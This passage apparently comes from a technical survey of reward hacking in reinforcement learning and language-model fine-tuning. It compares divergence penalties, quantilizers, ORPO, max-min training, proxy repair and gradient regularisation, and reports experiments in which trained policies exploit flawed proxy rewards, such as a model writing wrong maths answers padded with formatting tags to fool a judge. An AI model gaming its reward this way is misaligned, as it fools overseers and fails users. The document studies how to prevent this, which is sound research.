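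$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training programs often estimate the usual penalty by taking the difference between the trained and base models' log-probabilities at each token and multiplying it by the penalty weight. For language models, then, a penalty on actions already limits occupancies, provided that it is summed over the tokens.

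Lemma A.6 covers only the KL divergence. Lemma A.7 covers the simpler setting in which a whole answer counts as a single action. The density ratio of a prompt and its answer is then the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two policies, so limits on actions and on occupancies are the same for χ² and any other divergence computed from the density ratio.

χ² compounds across tokens instead of adding. If each of 100 tokens has a χ² of 0.1, regardless of the tokens before it, the χ² of the whole answer is $1.1^{100}-1$, or about 13,800, although the per-token values sum to 10. To limit χ² in a language model, designers therefore have to work with the probability ratio of the whole answer.

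### What a small KL divergence permits

The cellar also shows why the choice between KL and χ² matters. Suppose the proxy overstates the true reward by 10,000 in the cellar and is right everywhere else. The base policy ends up there with probability $10^{-8}$, so the mean squared error under the base policy is only 1. The new policy ends up there 1% of the time, which gives it an average error of 100. Its KL divergence is

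$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}}+0.99\ln 0.99\approx0.13.$$

Most designers would take this to mean that the policy had barely changed. The policy's χ² divergence is about 10,000, and its square root, 100, equals the actual average error.

The mismatch gets worse as the event gets rarer. If the event has probability $10^{-12}$ under the base policy, an error of a million on it still gives a mean squared error of only 1. A policy that reaches the event once in 1,000 runs has a KL divergence of only 0.02 from the base policy, but its average error is 1,000. So a limit on KL divergence and a known mean squared error under the base policy do not together bound the average error after training.

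The reason lies in what it costs to raise a density ratio further once it is already high. At a ratio of $w$, the KL divergence grows at a rate of $\ln w+1$ and χ² at a rate of $2w$. For a ratio of 1,000 these rates are 7.9 and 2,000. The optimal policies reflect the difference. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best density ratio is proportional to $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$. With a penalty of $\beta$ times half of χ², the form that Huang and colleagues use, it is

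$$w=\max\Big(0,\frac{\tilde R-\nu}{\beta}\Big),$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An action's probability therefore grows exponentially with its proxy reward under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a χ² penalty. The table applies both to the three-action example.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of C, KL | True return, KL | Share of C, χ² | True return, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
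| 1 | 0.05% | 0.75 | 0.03% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 0.39 | 0.07% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 82% | −16.12 | 0.12% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −20.00 | 1.0% | 0.79 |

The KL penalty can work here, but only in a narrow range of weights. At a weight of 1 the policy still takes the bad action B 12% of the time, and at 0.1 it mostly takes the disastrous action C. The best weight is about 0.45, which gives a true return of 0.94. The χ² penalty does better over the whole table, but also fails if it is weak enough. At a weight of 0.001 the policy takes C 10% of the time and its true return is −1.1.

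A KL limit has a further weakness in long runs. A policy that always adopts a behaviour the base policy adopts once in 22,000 runs has a total KL divergence of about 10. This divergence arises when the behaviour starts, and continuing adds almost none if the base policy would also tend to carry on once it had started. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study base policies that imitate trusted people. In a situation unlike any it has seen, an ideal imitator can't rule out simple behaviours, even if the people would never behave that way. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can exploit this to get nearly the highest possible proxy return with a small total KL divergence. Adding more examples of human behaviour reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

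They still prefer KL to total variation distance, which is an even weaker constraint. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability to anything, including actions the base policy never takes, which a finite KL divergence always excludes. Their remedy is to replace the base policy with an imitator that requests help when its uncertainty is high, instead of giving some probability to everything. With high probability, a policy that is close to this imitator in KL is at least as close to the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

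### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The cellar example relied on an error thousands of times larger than the typical error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study what happens if such errors are very rare. The proxy is again the true reward plus an independent error, $\tilde R=R+X$.

If the error is light-tailed, meaning that the average of $\exp(X/\beta)$ is finite, a KL penalty works well. The optimal density ratio is proportional to

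$$\exp\Big(\frac{R+X}{\beta}\Big)=\exp\Big(\frac R\beta\Big)\exp\Big(\frac X\beta\Big).$$

Because $R$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of the true reward. The policy therefore earns the same true return as if the designers had optimised the true reward itself with the same penalty. Weakening the penalty raises the true return towards its highest possible value, or without limit if the true reward has no upper bound.

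If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of $\exp(X/\beta)$ is infinite for every weight $\beta$. Then, for any KL limit, however small, some policy within that limit has an arbitrarily high proxy return but a true return no better than the base policy's. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Moving 0.24% of the policy's probability to outputs with such errors produces a KL divergence of at most 0.0024 × 41.4, or about 0.1, since $\ln 10^{18}$ is 41.4. The average proxy reward rises by more than 2,000, and the average true reward does not change. This error has a finite variance of 0.75, so a χ² limit of 0.1 would keep the rise in the average error below 0.28.

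The reassuring half of this result relies heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. In the three-action example, both rewards are bounded, so the error has no heavy tail, yet optimising with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 still leads to disaster. The proxy is wrong only about the worst action, so the error is far from independent of the true reward. A reward model that overrates one kind of bad answer has the same flaw.

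Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also measured the tails of real reward models, adapting a method for searching over token sequences to look for outputs with extreme scores. The results were consistent with light-tailed errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, but their results show that optimisation can uncover a tail that ordinary samples don't show. When they trained a model to attack a reward model with arbitrary token sequences under a KL penalty, its scores had a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution.

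### The case for KL

If the error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a limit on KL does bound the damage. Mroueh shows that an average reward can then rise above its base value by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The same inequality applies to an average error. A KL divergence of 0.13 allows the average error to rise by half a standard deviation, compared with 100 in the cellar.

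This also gives a version of the correlation bound with KL in place of χ². If $\tilde z-rz$, the part of the standardised proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance, Mroueh's inequality can replace Cauchy-Schwarz in the proof of Theorem 5.1. The result is

$$g\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde g-\sqrt{2(1-r^2)\,\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

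For best-of-$n$ sampling, KL is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so it grows far more slowly than χ². The table adds the KL-based guarantee to the earlier figures, which assume normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9.

| Draws | KL | χ² | Guarantee from χ² | Guarantee from KL | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 3.27 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| 60 | 3.11 | 29.3 | −0.04 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
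| 200 | 4.30 | 99.3 | −1.77 | 1.63 | 2.47 |

The guarantee from KL keeps rising after the one from χ² no longer holds. But it also requires an assumption about outputs that the base policy almost never produces, and designers can't confirm that assumption with an ordinary sample. Using KL helps a lot if a designer has good reason to believe that the proxy's errors are many, small and independent. Otherwise, the bound may be false.

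KL is also easier to estimate than χ². In the cellar example, the density ratio is a million in 1% of the new policy's runs and about 0.99 in the rest. A sample of 100 runs misses the cellar 37% of the time. The estimated χ² is then about zero instead of 10,000, and the estimated KL is about −0.01 instead of 0.13. The error in KL is much smaller, but the danger can't be seen from either estimate. Large ratios make a χ² penalty noisy in the same way during training.

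KL has some further theoretical advantages. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the gain in proxy reward under a KL penalty depends exactly on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and designers can estimate it from the base model's outputs before training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports that, with a KL penalty, a system that learns as it goes can keep its total loss growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas the loss in ordinary reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as the square root. But that loss is relative to the best penalised return, so it doesn't measure how much harm a faulty proxy does.

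Penalties other than KL also allow fast learning. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from recorded rewards. With a KL penalty, the number of records needed grows as the data cover the optimal policy less well. With penalties that stay strongly curved at large density ratios, such as χ², the number does not depend on this coverage. These results, too, are about the penalised return.

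### Training and sampling with a χ² penalty

Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models on people's comparisons, has no separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies $\ln w=\tilde R/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the method can use the model's own log-ratios in place of rewards. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* changes one line of this method, replacing $\ln w$ with $w+\ln w$, which amounts to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. A value of 10 then corresponds to a density ratio $w$ of 7.9 instead of about 22,000. The $\ln w$ term keeps every ratio above zero, so the comparisons can still determine the rewards.

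The resulting guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, as with the pessimistic methods described earlier. Huang and colleagues point out that a policy optimised with a KL penalty can fail to achieve this guarantee no matter what weight the penalty is given.

They later applied the χ² penalty to best-of-$n$ sampling, where the number of draws determines both how good the available answers are and how strongly the selection exploits the proxy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model under the base policy, and let $C$ be the value of $1+\chi^2$ for the policy designers want to match. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ignore constants and logarithms. In the worst case, best-of-$n$ with the best choice of $n$ has a loss of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, while the lowest achievable loss is $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. For $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, these are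 0.022 and 0.003.

Huang and colleagues achieve the lower figure by sampling from the χ²-penalised policy without training anything. Their method draws a batch of answers and uses their proxy scores to estimate $\nu$. It then considers the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to $\max(0,\tilde R-\nu)$, and returns the first one accepted. Drawing more answers no longer weakens the guarantee, because $\beta$ alone controls how hard the method optimises. The number of draws needed is roughly the range of the rewards divided by $\beta$. Sampling from a KL-penalised policy in the same way can take the exponential of that number. If the ratio is 20, the χ² version needs about 20 draws, while the KL version can need about 485 million. The designers still have to choose $\beta$, and the best value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which they may not know.

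### Capping the density ratio

KL and χ² belong to a family of measures called *Rényi divergences*, which have an order $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the Rényi divergence becomes KL, at 2 it is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Zhang and colleagues show that under a Rényi limit the optimal density ratio is usually proportional to

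$$\max(0,\tilde R-\nu)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Limiting a divergence of any order above 1 provably bounds how far the proxy can rise for a class of heavy-tailed rewards on which KL fails. It does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

As $\alpha$ grows, the exponent shrinks to zero. The density ratio is then the same for everything above the threshold and zero below it. This is the *quantilizer* that Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016): rank the base policy's options by proxy reward, keep the top fraction $q$, and choose among them with the base policy's relative probabilities. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

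$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The designers don't have to know what the cost is. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million runs, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes one at most once in 10,000 runs. If the cost is the size of the proxy's error, the average error rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. In the three-action example, keeping the top half of the options gives a true return of 0.996, higher than any return in the table of KL and χ² penalties. Keeping only the top thousandth gives −1.1, because C is then chosen a tenth of the time.

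The three limits require different knowledge of the proxy's error.

| Limit on the new policy | What designers must know about the error under the base policy | Largest rise in the average error |
|---|---|---|
| KL at most $D$ | Tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ |
| χ² at most $D$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\sigma\sqrt D$ |
| Density ratio at most $M$ | Average absolute error $\varepsilon$ | $(M-1)\,\varepsilon$ |

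A cap has to apply to whole runs, because a system that quantilizes each of ten successive choices with $q=0.1$ can make a course of events $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base policy. The options also need a sensible base distribution. Everitt and colleagues imagine a state with a falsely high reward that many policies pass through. A random choice among high-scoring policies would then mostly pick ones that lead to that state, so they choose among high-scoring states instead. If the system can stay in any state it likes, high rewards are common enough, and at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, the long-run loss is at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their extension to environments where the system has to keep moving is too demanding to run in practice.

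In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) arrive at the same policy for language models by penalising only the part of the density ratio above a cap $M$. To sample from it, they draw $N$ answers and return one at random from the $N/M$ with the highest proxy scores. Raising $N$ makes the method more accurate without raising the cap.

Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion about χ² from Huang and colleagues. They prove that best-of-$n$ is close to optimal for a well-chosen $n$, and that a χ² penalty can do worse than the cap by any factor. They measure success by win rate, the chance that an answer beats one from the base policy, and the proxy's error by how often it picks the wrong winner. Both measures ignore the size of a loss. In the three-action example, a policy that takes A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time has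 a win rate of 74.3%, close to the 75% for always taking A, but its true return is 0.79 instead of 1. Win rate is a reasonable standard when people can only compare answers and no answer does much harm. When a rare answer could be disastrous, the average true reward is a better standard, and the result in favour of best-of-$n$ doesn't carry over to it.

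## Do these conditions prevent reward hacking in trained systems?

The guarantees from correlation assume exact optimisation and known density ratios. Training a neural network by trial and error satisfies neither assumption, so only experiments can show how much the guarantees help. Experimenters need tasks where they know the true reward but can keep it out of training. *Correlated Proxies* uses five such tasks, three of which come from Pan and colleagues' work on misspecified rewards.

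| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short average commute | Average speed | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Few infections, low political cost, smooth changes of policy | The same without political cost | Imitates real and hand-written lockdown strategies |
| Glucose | Low health risk for a diabetic patient | Low cost of treatment | Imitates a conventional insulin controller |
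| Language model | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | A model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers |
| Tomato gridworld | Number of watered tomatoes | The same, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from where all tomatoes look watered | Trained on the true reward, then made to act at random 10% of the time |

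Laidlaw and colleagues sampled state-action pairs from each base policy and found a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward in all five tasks. They then trained on each proxy without any penalty. The trained policies mostly reached pairs with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, which the base policy was very unlikely to visit. In every task, the true return fell below the base policy's, so all five cases fit the definition of reward hacking relative to a base policy. Most of the tasks were already known for reward hacking, so this is a modest test of the definition, and it doesn't show how often correlated proxies fail in general.

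### Estimating the density ratio

The penalty in the lower bound depends on the density ratio $w$, which nobody can calculate directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a *discriminator*, a second neural network that learns to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Its output $d(s,a)$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\ln(1+e^{-d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[\ln(1+e^{d})\big].$$

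A single pair contributes $\mu_\pi\ln(1+e^{-d})+\mu_{\pi_0}\ln(1+e^{d})$ to this sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{d}=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio.

The next step is to turn the penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ into a change in the reward for each pair. Since $\chi^2$ is the sum of $\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\pi_0}$ over all pairs, minus 1, a small increase in the occupancy of one pair raises $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at a rate of $w/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the system therefore trains on

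$$\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1 and χ² is 4, the penalty is 0.5 for a pair that both policies visit equally often and 50 for a pair that the new policy visits 100 times as often as the other does. The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeatedly collects runs from both policies, trains the discriminator, adjusts the rewards, and updates the new policy with a standard training method.

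Large ratios make training unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty at a maximum value. Without clipping, training failed with numerical errors. Raising or lowering the maximum tenfold changed the results little. However, clipping stops the penalty from growing on the rarest state-action pairs, where that growth matters most to the theory.

### What the penalty achieved

The table gives the median true return over five training runs for every task except the language model. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

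| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
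| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy with the χ² penalty on occupancy improved on the base policy in all four tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11%, or 16% when the penalty applied to the states visited regardless of the action. The penalty prevented hacking in the pandemic task, but the proxy still lacked information about political cost.

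The gridworld result even beats training on the true reward. One likely reason is that the base policy had learned from the true reward, so staying close to that policy gave the system information that a designer with only a proxy wouldn't have.

The results depended more on whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancies than on whether it used KL or χ². In the glucose task, neither the KL nor the χ² penalty on actions improved on the base policy. The trained policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changed its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose level drifted far outside the healthy range. In the traffic task, penalties on actions did nearly as well as penalties on occupancies. χ² clearly outperformed KL only in the gridworld, and the table exaggerates that advantage because the full results include a KL run with a return of 7.32.

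These figures are for the best of several penalty weights, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the true return to pick it. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the weight this way, and the choice matters. In the glucose task, the χ² penalty on occupancy beat the base policy at three of the seven weights they tried. In the gridworld, the true return was 0.60 at a weight of 0.001 and 9.04 at 0.0025.

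The weight prescribed by the theorem, $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, is never more than one standard deviation of the proxy. At a weight of one full standard deviation, the exact optimum for any correlated proxy therefore has a true return at least as high as the base policy's. But in the glucose task, training at that weight gave a true return of −113.3, below the base policy's −72.6. This can't contradict the theorem, so either training missed the optimum or the density ratios were wrong.

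### Results for the language model

A language model needs no discriminator, because the training program can compute the density ratio of a whole answer from the two models' probabilities. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best penalty weights, it rose to 16.94 under χ² and 16.81 under KL.

The penalties differed more in reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the trained models' answers with the base model's. Over five runs with a χ² penalty, the trained model won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the comparisons. With a KL penalty it won between 11.9% and 53.8%, because the model in one run hacked the proxy despite the penalty. Models trained with the χ² penalty beat the base model at five of the nine penalty weights tested, spanning a hundredfold range, while those trained with the KL penalty beat it at only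 two.

Even so, a win rate of about 53% is a small gain. The true reward here is also only a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the policy could hack it too. For that reason, they did not train on it to set an upper limit, as they did in the other tasks.

### A better-trained discriminator and a stricter objective

Liu and colleagues reran ORPO on the same five tasks and found a flaw in its implementation. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, close to the 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) of a discriminator that outputs zero for every pair and so can't tell the two policies apart. When they trained the discriminator much longer in each cycle of their own method, its loss fell to about 0.2. The original penalty evidently had some effect, since training failed without it, but in the traffic task it probably wasn't an accurate χ² penalty.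 In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator against exact ratios and found a good match.

Liu and colleagues also tested their max-min objective, which maximises the return under the worst reward function with correlation $r$. The table compares it with ORPO. Worst-case returns are in standard deviations above the base policy and exclude pairs that the base policy never visited. The true returns come from new runs with their own baselines, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

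| Task | Base, true | ORPO, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true returns in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

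Max-min training has a better worst case in every task, but a better true return only in the pandemic and glucose tasks. This trade-off is expected because the true reward is rarely the worst one possible.

More troublingly, every worst-case return in the table is negative. The base policy scores zero on this measure, so in the worst case all of these trained policies do worse than no training. By the formula for the exact worst case, the return of −268 in traffic corresponds to a χ² of about 80,000. Given the policy's proxy gain and the correlation of 0.3 that Liu and colleagues assumed there, a positive guarantee would need a χ² below about 15. The theorem therefore didn't guarantee the improvement in true reward that the policies achieved in practice.

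In a variant of their method, Liu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. With only the proxy's features, the variant's worst-case return was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. With the true reward's features, which include commute time and political cost, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A positive worst case therefore guarantees improvement only if the designers have listed the right features, and these two proxies fail because their designers left one out.

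### Visits to unseen pairs

The worst-case figures leave out unseen pairs because the reward there could be anything. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on such pairs, and training the discriminator for longer halved that share. The max-min policy never visited them. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no unseen pairs for any policy, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have failed to recognise them.

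The gridworld is small enough to count how often each policy visits pairs that never appeared in 1,000 runs of the base policy. ORPO with the better-trained discriminator spent 0.0031% of its time on these unseen pairs, compared with 0.0010% for the max-min policy. On the seen pairs, this ORPO policy's worst case was −1.09, better than the max-min policy's −1.37. The max-min policy is therefore safer only if the reward on the unseen pairs could be lower than about −13,500 standard deviations. Since the base policy sometimes acts at random, many of the unseen pairs are probably rare rather than impossible, and a larger sample might have included them.

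### Sensitivity to the assumed correlation

Liu and colleagues trained with several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case return. This is closer to what a designer could do than selecting by the true return, but they calculated each policy's worst case with its own $r$, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They also seem to have departed from this rule in the gridworld, where they chose 0.4 although six other values had better worst-case returns on the seen pairs. The policy for 0.4 had the fewest visits to unseen pairs and the highest true return.

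They report the true return for nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and for the ORPO weights that the theorem assigns to those values. The following counts come from comparing these returns with the base policy's.

| Task | Values at which max-min beats the base policy | Values at which ORPO beats the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Glucose | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
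| Gridworld | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Neither method is reliable without a good choice of $r$. The max-min method is more sensitive to $r$ because its penalty coefficient, $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, changes by a factor of about 20 over this range, while ORPO's changes by a factor of 2.3. ORPO's results in the gridworld column also depend heavily on the implementation. Laidlaw and colleagues tried weights in the same range, and their policies stayed well above the base policy.

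In theory, assuming too low a correlation is safe, because it only makes the bound more cautious. But training with $r=0.1$ produced policies far worse than the base policy in all four tasks. In the glucose task, the true return was −169.3, against −79.7 for the base policy. Optimisation error seems a better explanation than the excessive caution Liu and colleagues suggest, because a perfectly cautious method would have returned the base policy. At $r=0.1$ the penalty has a coefficient of about 10, and small errors in the estimated density ratios can outweigh the proxy. Until training becomes more accurate, designers can't rely on a low $r$ to be safe.

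### Repairing the proxy

A penalty keeps the policy away from the proxy's flaw but doesn't remove the flaw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to remove it by having people compare runs of the policy trained on the proxy with runs of a base policy. Their method uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy. It then trains again on the corrected proxy and repeats the process.

Comparisons alone don't determine the correction, because raising the better run's reward fits them just as well as lowering the worse run's. The method favours lowering the worse run's reward, on the theory that most hacked proxies give some bad behaviour too much reward. It is also designed to avoid changing the reward on runs that the proxy already ranks correctly.

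Their Theorem 4.3 states that if the optimal policy for the corrected proxy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least the base policy's. The theorem assumes that people judge runs without error by regret, which is the expected return a run's actions gave up compared with the best available actions. It also assumes that people compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, and that the corrected proxy agrees with every comparison.

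A policy that is optimal for the corrected proxy has no regret under it, so the corrected proxy never ranks one of the policy's runs below a run of the base policy. If the policy is unchanged from the previous round, people have already compared its runs with the base policy's, and the corrected proxy matches their answers. Each of the policy's runs therefore has at most as much true regret as every run of the base policy. A policy's average regret is the gap between its return and the best possible return, so the policy's true return is at least as high as the base policy's.

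This proof doesn't need a correlation or density ratio because the comparisons cover the runs that the optimised policy produces. But nobody could compare every possible run in a realistic environment, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

The experiments depart from these assumptions because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the comparisons from the true reward, with random errors, and based them on return instead of regret. They used the four tasks other than the language model, with three training runs each and weaker base policies, such as one that waters only some of the tomatoes. The repaired proxies led to policies better than the base policy in all four tasks, and matched or beat every alternative, including training on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. These tasks favour repair, because a policy that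 stays close to a weak base policy misses a lot of possible improvement.

Repairing a proxy doesn't always make it safe to optimise further. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for longer on the final proxies, true returns held steady or rose in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the glucose task. The comparisons covered only behaviour reached in earlier, shorter training.

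### Looking for outputs on which the proxy is accurate

For language models, another approach is to steer training towards answers that the proxy scores correctly, even if they are far from the base model's. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by penalising the size of the training gradient. With $\phi$ for the model's parameters and $J$ for the proxy return, they maximise

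$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is here the strength of the penalty. This favours flat maxima, where small changes in the model barely change the proxy return. They argue that hacked answers tend to sit on sharp peaks instead. For example, a few odd formatting marks might turn a low score into a high one. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, two similar answers with very different proxy scores show that the proxy is wrong about at least one of them.

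The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have, so the evidence is mainly experimental. Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. During training, they measured how well the proxy predicted the larger model's preferences between the current policy's answers. They also regularly reset the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient first grew and the proxy reward rose quickly. As training continued, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's answers.

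So agreement between the proxy and the true reward doesn't always decline as a policy moves away from the base policy. In a separate test with a weak reward model, a strong gradient penalty led to answers on which the proxy was more accurate than on its own training data. The χ² bound can't reflect this improvement because it is a worst-case bound for any departure from the base policy.

In the clearest case of reward hacking in the experiments, a small language model scored answers to school maths problems. It had the correct answer to each problem but still gave high scores to wrong answers full of brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on test problems.

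| Training with the judge | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model's accuracy ended far below its starting point, which counts as hacking relative to the base policy. The smaller model's accuracy peaked early and then fell, but it stayed above its starting point, so the model didn't hack the judge under this definition.

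The gradient penalty also beat the KL penalty when models trained on a learned reward model for general instructions. The margin was under two percentage points for the two smaller models and about six for the largest, a three-billion-parameter model. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty and used the win rate to decide when to stop training, so these comparisons, too, relied on a measure of true performance. The main comparisons don't include a χ² penalty.

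Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can be wrong over a wide, flat region, so a small gradient doesn't prove that the proxy is right. For example, if a marking program accepts every answer in one style, a model that always writes in that style has a gradient close to zero, so the penalty has no effect. The researchers didn't see this in their experiments, but they advise users to monitor separately for kinds of reward hacking that the theory doesn't cover.
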